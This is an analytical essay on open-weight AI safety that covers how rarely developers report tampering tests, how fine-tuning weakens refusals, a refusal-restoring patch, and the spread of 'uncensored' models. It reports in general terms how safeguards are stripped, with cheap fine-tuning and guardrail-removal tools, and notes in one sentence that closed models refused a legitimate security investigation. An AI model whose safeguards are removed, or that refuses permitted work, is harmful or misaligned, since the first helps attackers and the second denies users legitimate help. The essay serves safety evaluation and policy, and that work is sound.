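Casper and colleagues note that some of the paragraph-length accounts in the first row concern safety training late in a model's development, rather than filtering data before the main training. The evidence that data curation slows harmful retraining comes from early filtering, so even the first row is less encouraging than it looks.

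Choosing models by popularity also leaves out some of the strongest ones. The ten include LLaDA-8B, a small model whose developers may have seen little danger in it, but not Kimi K2, which OpenAI used as a comparison for gpt-oss. A survey of the most capable models might have found a different proportion, but probably not many more tests, because gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

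Casper and colleagues also examined image and video generators that two earlier studies had linked to deepfakes. They count five in their text but list six in their table, because only the table includes Stable Video Diffusion. None of the developers' reports on the six models mentions tampering tests, and only those for FLUX and Wan2.x mention safety-related data curation. This omission is harder to excuse than the one for language models, because people already modify image models to cause harm. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

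### Reasons for the silence

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. Their table also ranks disclosures by length, not quality, so a paragraph about a weak test would rank above two sentences about a thorough one. It leaves out external filters, although Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published separate filter models to accompany their main ones.

Casper and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for the gaps but do not say which they think is most likely. Developers may not be using these techniques, may be using them without writing about them, or may be waiting for techniques that work.

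The lack of good methods explains missing defences against tampering better than it explains missing test results. A developer could reasonably skip a defence that outsiders will undo within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. But a basic test needs only a set of questions and a known way of removing refusals, both of which exist. It is more likely that developers either ran no tests or did not publish the results.

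A regulator would want to know whether companies have unpublished tampering test results or have not run the tests. If results exist, a duty to publish would bring out useful evidence within weeks. Otherwise, companies would have to admit that they had run no tests. Deployers could use that information too, but someone would still have to do the testing.

### Technical reports from 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the technical report on two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released as previews. Its table of contents lists tests on standard benchmarks and on Chinese writing, search, office work and programming, but no section on safety. The report could still include a sentence or paragraph on safety elsewhere, so the table of contents shows only that it would fall below the top level of Casper and colleagues' scale.

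DeepSeek describes filtering its web data to remove machine-generated and templated text that might make the model worse, but Casper and colleagues do not count filtering for quality as a safeguard. DeepSeek also prioritized scientific papers when it collected long documents, which makes it more important to know whether it left out hazardous ones. The company estimates that its larger model is only about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning ability.

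In its report on a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek writes that its evaluation after the final training "focuses primarily on reasoning and agentic capabilities". The agentic tests, which measure how well a model carries out tasks on its own, include three cybersecurity benchmarks. DeepSeek presents the results as evidence of usefulness, but a safety evaluator can also use them to measure danger, as a lower bound on what someone could get from a modified version.

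The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model designed for use in Korea. Its evaluation covers English benchmarks, Korean benchmarks and Korean office work, none of which is a safety test.

Three reports are too few to update the one-in-ten figure. A developer may also describe its safety tests in a separate document, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Still, the gaps that Paskov and colleagues found in releases up to April 2026 suggest that the lack of disclosure has continued.

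### What Meta reports about Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model, in August 2026. Its compressed versions run on a single consumer graphics card. The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, contains much more safety information than the DeepSeek and Solar evaluations just described. Meta rates the risk from chemistry and biology as "moderate or lower" and gives the scores on which it based that rating.

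Meta compared Muse Glimmer with two open models of similar size, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, and with the much larger Kimi K3. On six tests of chemistry, biology and laboratory work, Muse Glimmer scored between 1.7 and 17.4 points below Kimi K3. Meta argued from marginal risk, concluding that the release was unlikely to "materially enable new threats".

The comparison with Kimi K3 is less reassuring when attackers have only one graphics card and cannot run a model of that size. Their realistic alternatives are Gemma and Qwen. Muse Glimmer beat both on two of the six tests, by 0.6 points on multiple-choice biology and by 4.4 on ProtocolQA, the test of laboratory procedures. Gemma scored highest of the three on the other four. On these figures, the release added little capability even for these attackers.

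But the card contains no results for a fine-tuned or edited version, although Meta lists fine-tuning as one use of the full-precision weights. The missing test may matter little for quiz questions, which models usually answer without refusing. It matters more for practical skills that extra training might improve, which is why OpenAI tried such training on gpt-oss.

For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested the model together with filters on its input and output, which anyone running the weights can leave out. Meta also tested two compressed (quantised) versions, which lost an average of 0.2% and 1.0% on accuracy across 15 benchmarks, but the model card gives no corresponding figures for refusals. Quantisation can weaken safeguards, and most people with an ordinary computer will use a quantised version.

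Meta inferred that the risks from cyberattacks and loss of control were moderate or lower, without measuring them directly, because Muse Glimmer is generally weaker than the closed model Muse Spark, which has those ratings. This reasoning is sound as far as ability goes. But if any part of Muse Spark's rating depended on Meta's control over access, that part cannot apply to a model anyone can download. For its methods, Meta refers readers to its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which also describes how the company protects Muse Spark's weights, a protection Muse Glimmer does not have.

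NVIDIA (2026), which also offers the model, lists as undisclosed both the size of the training data and how Meta collected it. An outside evaluator who wanted to test whether an attacker could restore filtered knowledge would first have to find out whether Meta had filtered any.

### What outsiders have filled in

Outsiders can run some of the missing tests once the weights are public. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released that month. CAISI tested the model's ability in cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics. It also found that the model's answers matched the Chinese government's positions about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

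CAISI reported no tampering tests of Kimi K2 Thinking, so its results do not show how easily someone could remove the model's refusals or how much more dangerous further training could make it. The results do provide a baseline for the released version. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on one cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 42.2% for gpt-oss, and 40.0% on another, compared with 49.5%. CAISI seems mainly to have wanted to compare Chinese models with American ones, and testing the released version is enough for that.

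The evaluation also shows that a survey based on downloads can miss capable models. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but it had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in its own first month.

Outsiders will find the largest models hardest to test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on another family of open models, lists GLM-5.3 at 743 billion parameters and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone take up

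2.8 trillion × 2 bytes = 5.6 terabytes

That would fill 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and fine-tuning would need more. Compression would reduce the number of chips, but Kimi K3 would still be far too large for any of the three shared toolkits. Few universities could modify Kimi K3, so for models of this size the public depends heavily on what the developer chooses to report.

### Promises in safety frameworks

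Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out how they intend to identify and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion would score 54%.

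Nuclear power is a demanding standard for a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. The 54% figure is more informative because it is based only on promises that some AI company has already made. The corresponding figure for risk analysis and evaluation, the part most relevant to testing, is 39%, the lowest of the four parts.

The wording of a promise also affects whether anyone can enforce it. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing important decisions. If a company promises appropriate evaluations but tests only the released version of an open-weight model, it has not clearly broken that promise.

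In California, vague wording may also be legally safer. As Stelling and colleagues explain, the state's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised to fine-tune every open-weight model before release could be fined for skipping one, but it would be much harder to fine a company that had promised only to do what is appropriate. The law may therefore discourage developers from making the most useful promises unless regulators specify the tests themselves.

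Some disclosure promises do not cover open-weight models because they apply only to the systems a company classes as its most capable. Meta's Safety & Preparedness Reports are meant to show how the company meets its standards for those systems. Meta says the reports will include evaluation results, the reasons for its decisions and an account of "where our evaluations fell short". Muse Glimmer does not count as frontier AI under Meta's framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, and Meta says it assessed the model out of prudence.

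Spending less effort on weaker models is sensible, but a single threshold applies equally to open and closed models of the same ability, even though Meta can withdraw only the closed ones. Setting lower thresholds for open-weight models, as Tse and colleagues propose, would account for this difference.

### Measuring reports against a checklist

Better reporting would help even if companies ran no more tests than they do now. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting models' results on chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 items, some of which are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The items include the number of questions, the scoring method, human experts' scores and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

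The item about which safeguards were active during the test is particularly useful for open-weight models. McCaslin and colleagues point out that reporting only results with safeguards in place can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone bypasses them. An honest answer to this item would show readers whether the developer had tested only the released version. However, the standard covers the quality of the report, so a clear description of a weak test can still do well.

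*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 items, at least one report gave at least part of the information. The counts for individual tests were lower. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable items for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic satisfied at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

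All three models are closed, so the results are not direct evidence about open-weight developers. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, and some other companies had published too little to compare. The results still show that even companies with established safety teams leave out a lot.

None of the three reports satisfied the remaining seven items, which include an example question, a full account of how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities, and the conditions that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The last two matter even more in a tampering evaluation, because a low score may only mean that the attack was weak, and a reader who doesn't know the developer's thresholds cannot judge how close the result came to them.

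Small details of a test can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to choose one right answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every right answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format did not show.

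ProtocolQA scores could mislead a reader in the same way. Meta gives Muse Glimmer a score of 80.2%, whereas the modified gpt-oss scored only 28.2% in OpenAI's study. A model small enough for a home computer seems unlikely to be nearly three times as good at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI had changed the test from multiple choice to open-ended questions for its o3 report, so the two companies probably used different formats, though Meta's card does not say which format it used.

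STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks, not red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It could therefore apply to a biology benchmark run on a modified model, but not to a test of how long a model keeps refusing harmful requests under tampering. A version for tampering would have to add details of the attack, such as its budget.

### When details help an attacker

McCaslin and colleagues warn that publishing details of dangerous-capability tests could also help malicious users or draw their attention to possibilities they had not considered. The risk is greater for tampering evaluations, because a complete description of the method explains how to carry out the attack.

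How much a published detail helps an attacker depends on what is already public. Models without refusals are already easy to find, so an attacker gains almost nothing from reading that one more model lost its refusals within a small budget. But far fewer people have tried to train a model in dangerous skills, and the difficult part may be finding material that works. A developer who named the documents that most improved a model's virology score would save an attacker that search.

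Software companies ask researchers to report flaws privately and wait for a fix before publishing them. This works less well for open weights, because a fix does not reach the copies people already have. A delay can still give deployers time to add filters to their own products, but private reporting is much more useful before release.

A developer can use security as an excuse to hide a poor test or a bad result. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print a statement from that body in the public report. The body could, for example, confirm that the developer's attack was strong without describing it. When Reed and colleagues graded reports, they accepted such a statement in place of details the developer withheld for security reasons.

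An evaluator who has repeated a developer's tampering attack can vouch for much more than one who has spent a few days reading the developer's description of it. The evaluator's statement should therefore specify what the evaluator examined, how much time it had, and whether the developer could edit its conclusions.

### What a report can safely contain

Most of the information a reader needs to judge a tampering evaluation would be of little use to an attacker. The table divides a report's contents on that basis.

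| Subject | Safe to publish in most cases | For an independent evaluator only |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and the safeguards active in each test | Access to the modified copies |
| Attack | Class of modification and number of attempts, including failures | Settings, training examples and software |
| Budget | Approximate steps, computing time and cost | What the evaluators spent on each stage |
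| Harm | Scores before and after, margins of error and expert baselines | The model's harmful answers |
| Questions | Number, format and one redacted example | The full set |
| General ability | Scores before and after | Usually nothing more |
| Decision | Results that would have delayed or stopped the release | Reasoning that depends on sensitive details |

Publishing the example question carries some risk, which Reed and colleagues suggest reducing by removing the most sensitive parts, such as the name of a pathogen. They also think future models are much less likely to learn the answers in training if developers publish one question rather than a whole test. They propose that developers announce in advance what evidence would indicate a serious increase in risk, without having to treat it as a binding limit. This would suit companies such as OpenAI that prefer to weigh the evidence as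 a whole.

The hardest decision is whether to disclose the attack's budget. If a small budget is enough to give a model real biological expertise, disclosing the figure might encourage someone to try the attack, so the developer could publish a broad range instead. But if even a range is too alarming to publish, releasing the model's weights would be far more dangerous than disclosing the budget.

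A developer that has run no tampering tests can also say so. Disclosing this in one sentence would not help attackers, and deployers would know that no test was run, which they cannot tell from an empty cell in Casper and colleagues' table.

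## What deployers inherit when nobody has tested the modified model

Even a thorough, fully published evaluation covers only one set of weights. Many deployers run a different set because they, or someone before them, fine-tuned the model, merged it with another or quantised it to run on cheaper hardware. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that a developer's evaluation does not transfer to such derivatives. A model that passed its tests may have many derivatives that would have failed them, and no mechanism ensures that anyone tests these versions before people use them.

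Toh and Jain ran no tests of their own and rely on earlier experiments, most of which involved deliberate attacks. In one, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. The experiment shows how unsafe a modified model can be, but it doesn't measure the typical case.

How well a result carries over also depends on what the developer measured. A refusal rate is fragile, because almost any change to the weights can move it. A low score on hazardous knowledge is more reliable, since neither quantising a model nor fine-tuning it on a bank's customer-service examples adds knowledge of biology. A worst-case capability test should carry over best, because the developer has already tried to make the most dangerous derivative it could. It becomes unreliable only if someone adds skills that the developer's attack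 did not produce. Toh and Jain's conclusion is therefore right about refusal rates but too broad about capability.

Refusal is the model behavior that a deployer's customers will notice. A helpline operator mostly wants to know whether its chatbot will say something dangerous or abusive, and the developer's figures are a poor guide to that once the weights have changed.

### Safeguards lost by accident

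The usual reference for accidental loss of safeguards is a 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* As Toh and Jain summarise it, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples weakens a model's safeguards, and even harmless training data can do so. Hossain and colleagues later included harmless fine-tuning in TamperBench, where the average harm score after fine-tuning was 0.35 without an added defence.

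In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) took 12 models that other people had fine-tuned and published, and compared them with the two small originals they were related to, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen. They used 15 public benchmarks to give each model four scores from 0 to 100, for refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests and general ability. The table shows how many points five of the models gained or lost compared with the original. All five were built for coding or for function calling (writing instructions that other software can carry out).

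| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, coding | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Llama, function calling (APIGen) | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Llama, function calling (Instruct-v2) | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Qwen, coding | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen, function calling | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

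Four of the five modified models refused fewer harmful requests than the original. The fifth refused more of them, but it also refused so many harmless ones that a business could hardly use it. A deployer who tested only for harmful answers would have rated it the safest of the five.

Han and Takahashi did not train these models and often could not know how their makers had trained them, so the models are not a controlled test of harmless fine-tuning. The group averages are even less suitable as a test, because the groups include unusual models. The eight Llama models lost an average of 4.9 points on harmful requests, but one was the version from before Meta's final training and another had been edited to remove its refusals.

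The smaller differences may also be noise. Three AI judges marked the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 answers. The Llama model with its refusals removed lost only 1.9 points on harmful requests, so either the edit hardly worked or the scoring missed much of its effect. A loss of one to three points is therefore weak evidence of a real change. The Qwen coding model's losses, however, are large enough to worry a deployer.

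### What a careful deployer would check

A deployer first needs to record the exact version of the model it downloaded, the original model, and everyone who modified it in between. When Han and Takahashi chose models to study, they checked whether each one's description stated its task, training method, data and safety. A deployer can check for the same four things. Before building a product on a merged model, for example, the deployer should find out whether any of its ancestors had their refusals removed.

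A good description does not replace a test, because models ranged from nearly unchanged to much worse whether or not they came with safety notes. Han and Takahashi also tried a shortcut, measuring how far the internal pattern associated with refusal had moved from its position in the original model. In the Qwen coding model, the pattern had barely moved even though the model's scores had dropped a lot.

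The deployer therefore has to question the model itself, with the same requests at each stage:

1. the original developer's release
2. the derivative as downloaded
3. the deployer's own fine-tuned version
4. the version that customers will use, after any quantisation and with the product's instructions, tools and filters in place.

Suppose a bank sends 500 harmful requests at each of four stages, and the model answers 10, 12, 60 and 65 of them. Most of the increase came at the third stage, the bank's own fine-tuning, so the bank should change its training examples or add safety examples to them. If the number had jumped at the second stage instead, the bank would do better to pick another derivative.

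This is much easier than the tests expected of a developer. The bank does not have to search for the strongest attack, because the modification it cares about is the one it has just made. It does need enough requests. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 100 will still refuse all of them in a 300-request test about 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A deployer's test also needs varied requests. The nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism's press release *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports a pilot test of 27 models in which presenting the same request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. A bank that tested only openly malicious requests would miss this weakness. In the same pilot, 15% of responses opened with a refusal but supplied the content anyway, so a scoring program that checks only the first sentence will undercount harmful answers.

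A deployer that runs the model on its own servers can use filters, watch for abuse, limit use and suspend accounts, as the developer of a closed model can. If it finds that fine-tuning has weakened the model, it can return to the previous version the same day. A deployer that puts the weights inside a phone app gives up most of that control, and should test more before releasing the app.

The deployer has to repeat the tests after each update. A corrected release from the original developer does not include the bank's fine-tuning, so the bank has to fine-tune the new version, which may weaken it again. The deployer also has to retest after connecting the model to a new tool, even if the weights stay the same, because a harmful answer may then become a harmful action.

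All this describes what a careful deployer would do. Han and Takahashi also propose a procedure, but do not measure how many organisations follow one.

### A patch instead of retraining

A deployer that finds weakened safeguards could repeat the safety training. Han and Takahashi say this is often infeasible because of the computing cost, the delay to the product and the lack of information about how the derivative was trained. They do not quantify any of these obstacles. The computing may be affordable for a small model, but few deployers have the original developer's safety examples or staff who know how to use them.

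An alternative is the Safety Direction Adapter, a small file of weight changes that strengthens refusal. It is computed once from the original model, by comparing the model's internal activations on different kinds of request, and can then be added to any model fine-tuned from that original. This requires no further training, and the deployer can remove the file if it causes trouble. For the smallest models, one version took a minute or two to compute on a single older chip.

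The table shows the average scores of the fine-tuned models before and after the patch. The overall score also includes the score for refusing cyber misuse, which improved by about 3 to 9 points in every group.

| Models | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests | General ability | Overall | Original model, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 50.9 → 59.3 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 | 36.1 → 38.4 | 40.2 |
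| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 64.7 → 68.2 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 | 43.3 → 46.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 66.0 → 67.2 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 | 46.7 → 47.3 | 52.8 |
| Qwen, 27 billion | 52.7 → 58.3 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 | 50.8 → 50.5 | 54.4 |

The patch made models refuse more harmful requests in every group, but it also made them refuse more harmless ones. The trade-off looks worthwhile for the two groups of small models, but the losses slightly outweighed the gains for the 27-billion-parameter models, which are closer to what a business would use. RESTA, an older patch, raised the small Llama models' overall score by 2.3 points, the same as the newer patch did. It increased refusals of harmful requests by less, but did not increase refusals of harmless ones.

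Averages also hide failures. Three of the eight small Llama models scored lower overall after the patch, including the coding model in the earlier table, which lost 2.0 points. Computing the patch with a different set of harmless requests improved the overall result for two models on which it had worked badly. That is a hopeful sign for the method, but a deployer has to test again after applying the patch and may have to try more than one.

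Han and Takahashi built the patch with about 60% of the requests in each benchmark and scored it on the rest. The results show that it works on new requests of a similar kind, but it might do worse on others. They did not test it against people who keep rewording a request until it works, or against automated searches for effective prompts. No human checked the judges' marks. When they used a single judge instead of the majority verdict, the patch's effect on harmful requests sometimes changed from a gain to a loss.

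They warn that the method can weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them, and they plan to release the patches in stages. The patch doesn't protect against someone who has the weights, because that person can leave it out.

### How many stripped models there are

Some available models have had their safeguards deliberately removed. Counts of these models depend heavily on the search criteria. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found more than 11,000 uncensored models by starting with a few known examples and following the links between models and the data behind them. WXXI News reported a lower figure in May 2026, over 6,000 on Hugging Face, because it counted only models edited in one particular way. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July, based on tags that indicate missing safeguards. CBS News' *Researchers asked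 AI models to help with terrorist operations* gives a figure of more than 29,000 by late September, based on repositories that advertised their models as uncensored or without safeguards.

These numbers can't be read as a trend, because they would show the supply halving between August 2025 and May 2026 and then more than quadrupling by the autumn. The best evidence of growth is the comparison in WXXI News, in which the number of models with one kind of edit rose about tenfold from 2024. Several repositories can also hold the same model in different sizes, so 29,000 repositories may contain far fewer distinct models.

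The use of altered models is harder to measure than their supply. The maker of one program for removing guardrails says people have downloaded models made with it 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The figure is his own, and one person can account for many downloads. WXXI News describes the evidence of use as anecdotal, including a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an uncensored model to research explosives.

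Tech Against Terrorism ran a second, larger test in October 2026, using 627 requests that someone planning a terrorist attack might make. Press reports give different totals, and LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* explains that the group tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models gave at least one complete answer and another 51 gave useful advice. The remaining two ranked models, both made by Anthropic, provisionally passed. CBS News reports that three in five models failed, which fits the 81, because a single complete answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail.

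Open and closed models did about equally well in their released form, but all 13 models with their safeguards removed failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for refusing, while a copy without safeguards scored about 3. Falcon3-7B scored 99, but its stripped copy gave 12 suggestions for setting up a fake charity for a terrorist group.

The test's makers acknowledge that it measures whether a model supplies what the user asks for, not whether the user could act on it. The organisation found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot, a stripped model that a self-described Nazi had given a persona and was selling. The chatbot shows that a stranger can turn a public model into a product, but one case is little evidence of how often this happens.

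### What hosting platforms check

According to ConductAtlas' third-party summary, *Hugging Face content policy*, uploaders must take steps before publishing to reduce the risk that others will use their content to generate certain kinds of harmful material, including child sexual exploitation and support for terrorism. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and users can complain about its decisions.

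Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks while thousands of models without safeguards remained. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that it moderates continually and that a model without refusals is not necessarily harmful. He gave the example of Hugging Face's own investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents. Advanced closed models refused to help because they misclassified the work as an attack, so the company used Chinese open-weight models.

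GitHub told the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times carried, that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns. It allows code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value.

Tech Against Terrorism wants platforms to go further by keeping modified models that fail an independent test out of search results and recommendations, and by verifying the identity of anyone who wants access. Jernite welcomed the benchmark but said some of the recommendations were incompatible with open research. Identity checks would inconvenience legitimate users, such as security researchers. They would also do little about copies already on people's computers, and stripped versions of popular models appear within three days of release. Still, hiding a model from search would make it harder to find for people who do not know where else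 to look.

For deployers, the bigger gap is in detecting models that lost their safeguards by accident. A moderator can recognise a model marketed for crime from its description, but a coding model that lost its safeguards accidentally has an ordinary description, so only a test would reveal the loss.

Such a test might be cheap. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, told CBS News that the benchmark cost $500. If that covered all 162 models, it comes to about $3 each, and testing 29,000 repositories would cost

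29,000 × ($500 ÷ 162) ≈ $90,000

This leaves out staff time and the cost of running models that no online service offers, so the total would be higher. A platform could start with its most downloaded derivatives and show the scores next to the download button. Deployers would still have to test their own changes, but they would know more about the model they had downloaded.

### The deployer's copy and everyone else's

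A bank that tests its own chatbot carefully still cannot stop a stranger from removing the refusals from another copy of the model, so that problem remains with the developer. Tech Against Terrorism therefore asks developers to filter hazardous material out of their training data, test before release how hard it is to remove each model's refusals, and publish the results. It also argues that "informed buyers move companies faster than rules do".

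Customer demand could plausibly push developers to test for accidental loss of safeguards. A company whose business is fine-tuning models has good reason to prefer one that keeps its safeguards through ordinary training, and would pay attention to a published score. It has much less reason to care how quickly a stranger could remove the safeguards from another copy, because its own product would be just as safe either way. Buyers may even prefer the model that is easiest to modify. If so, customer demand will do little to make developers run the tests that matter most for misuse.
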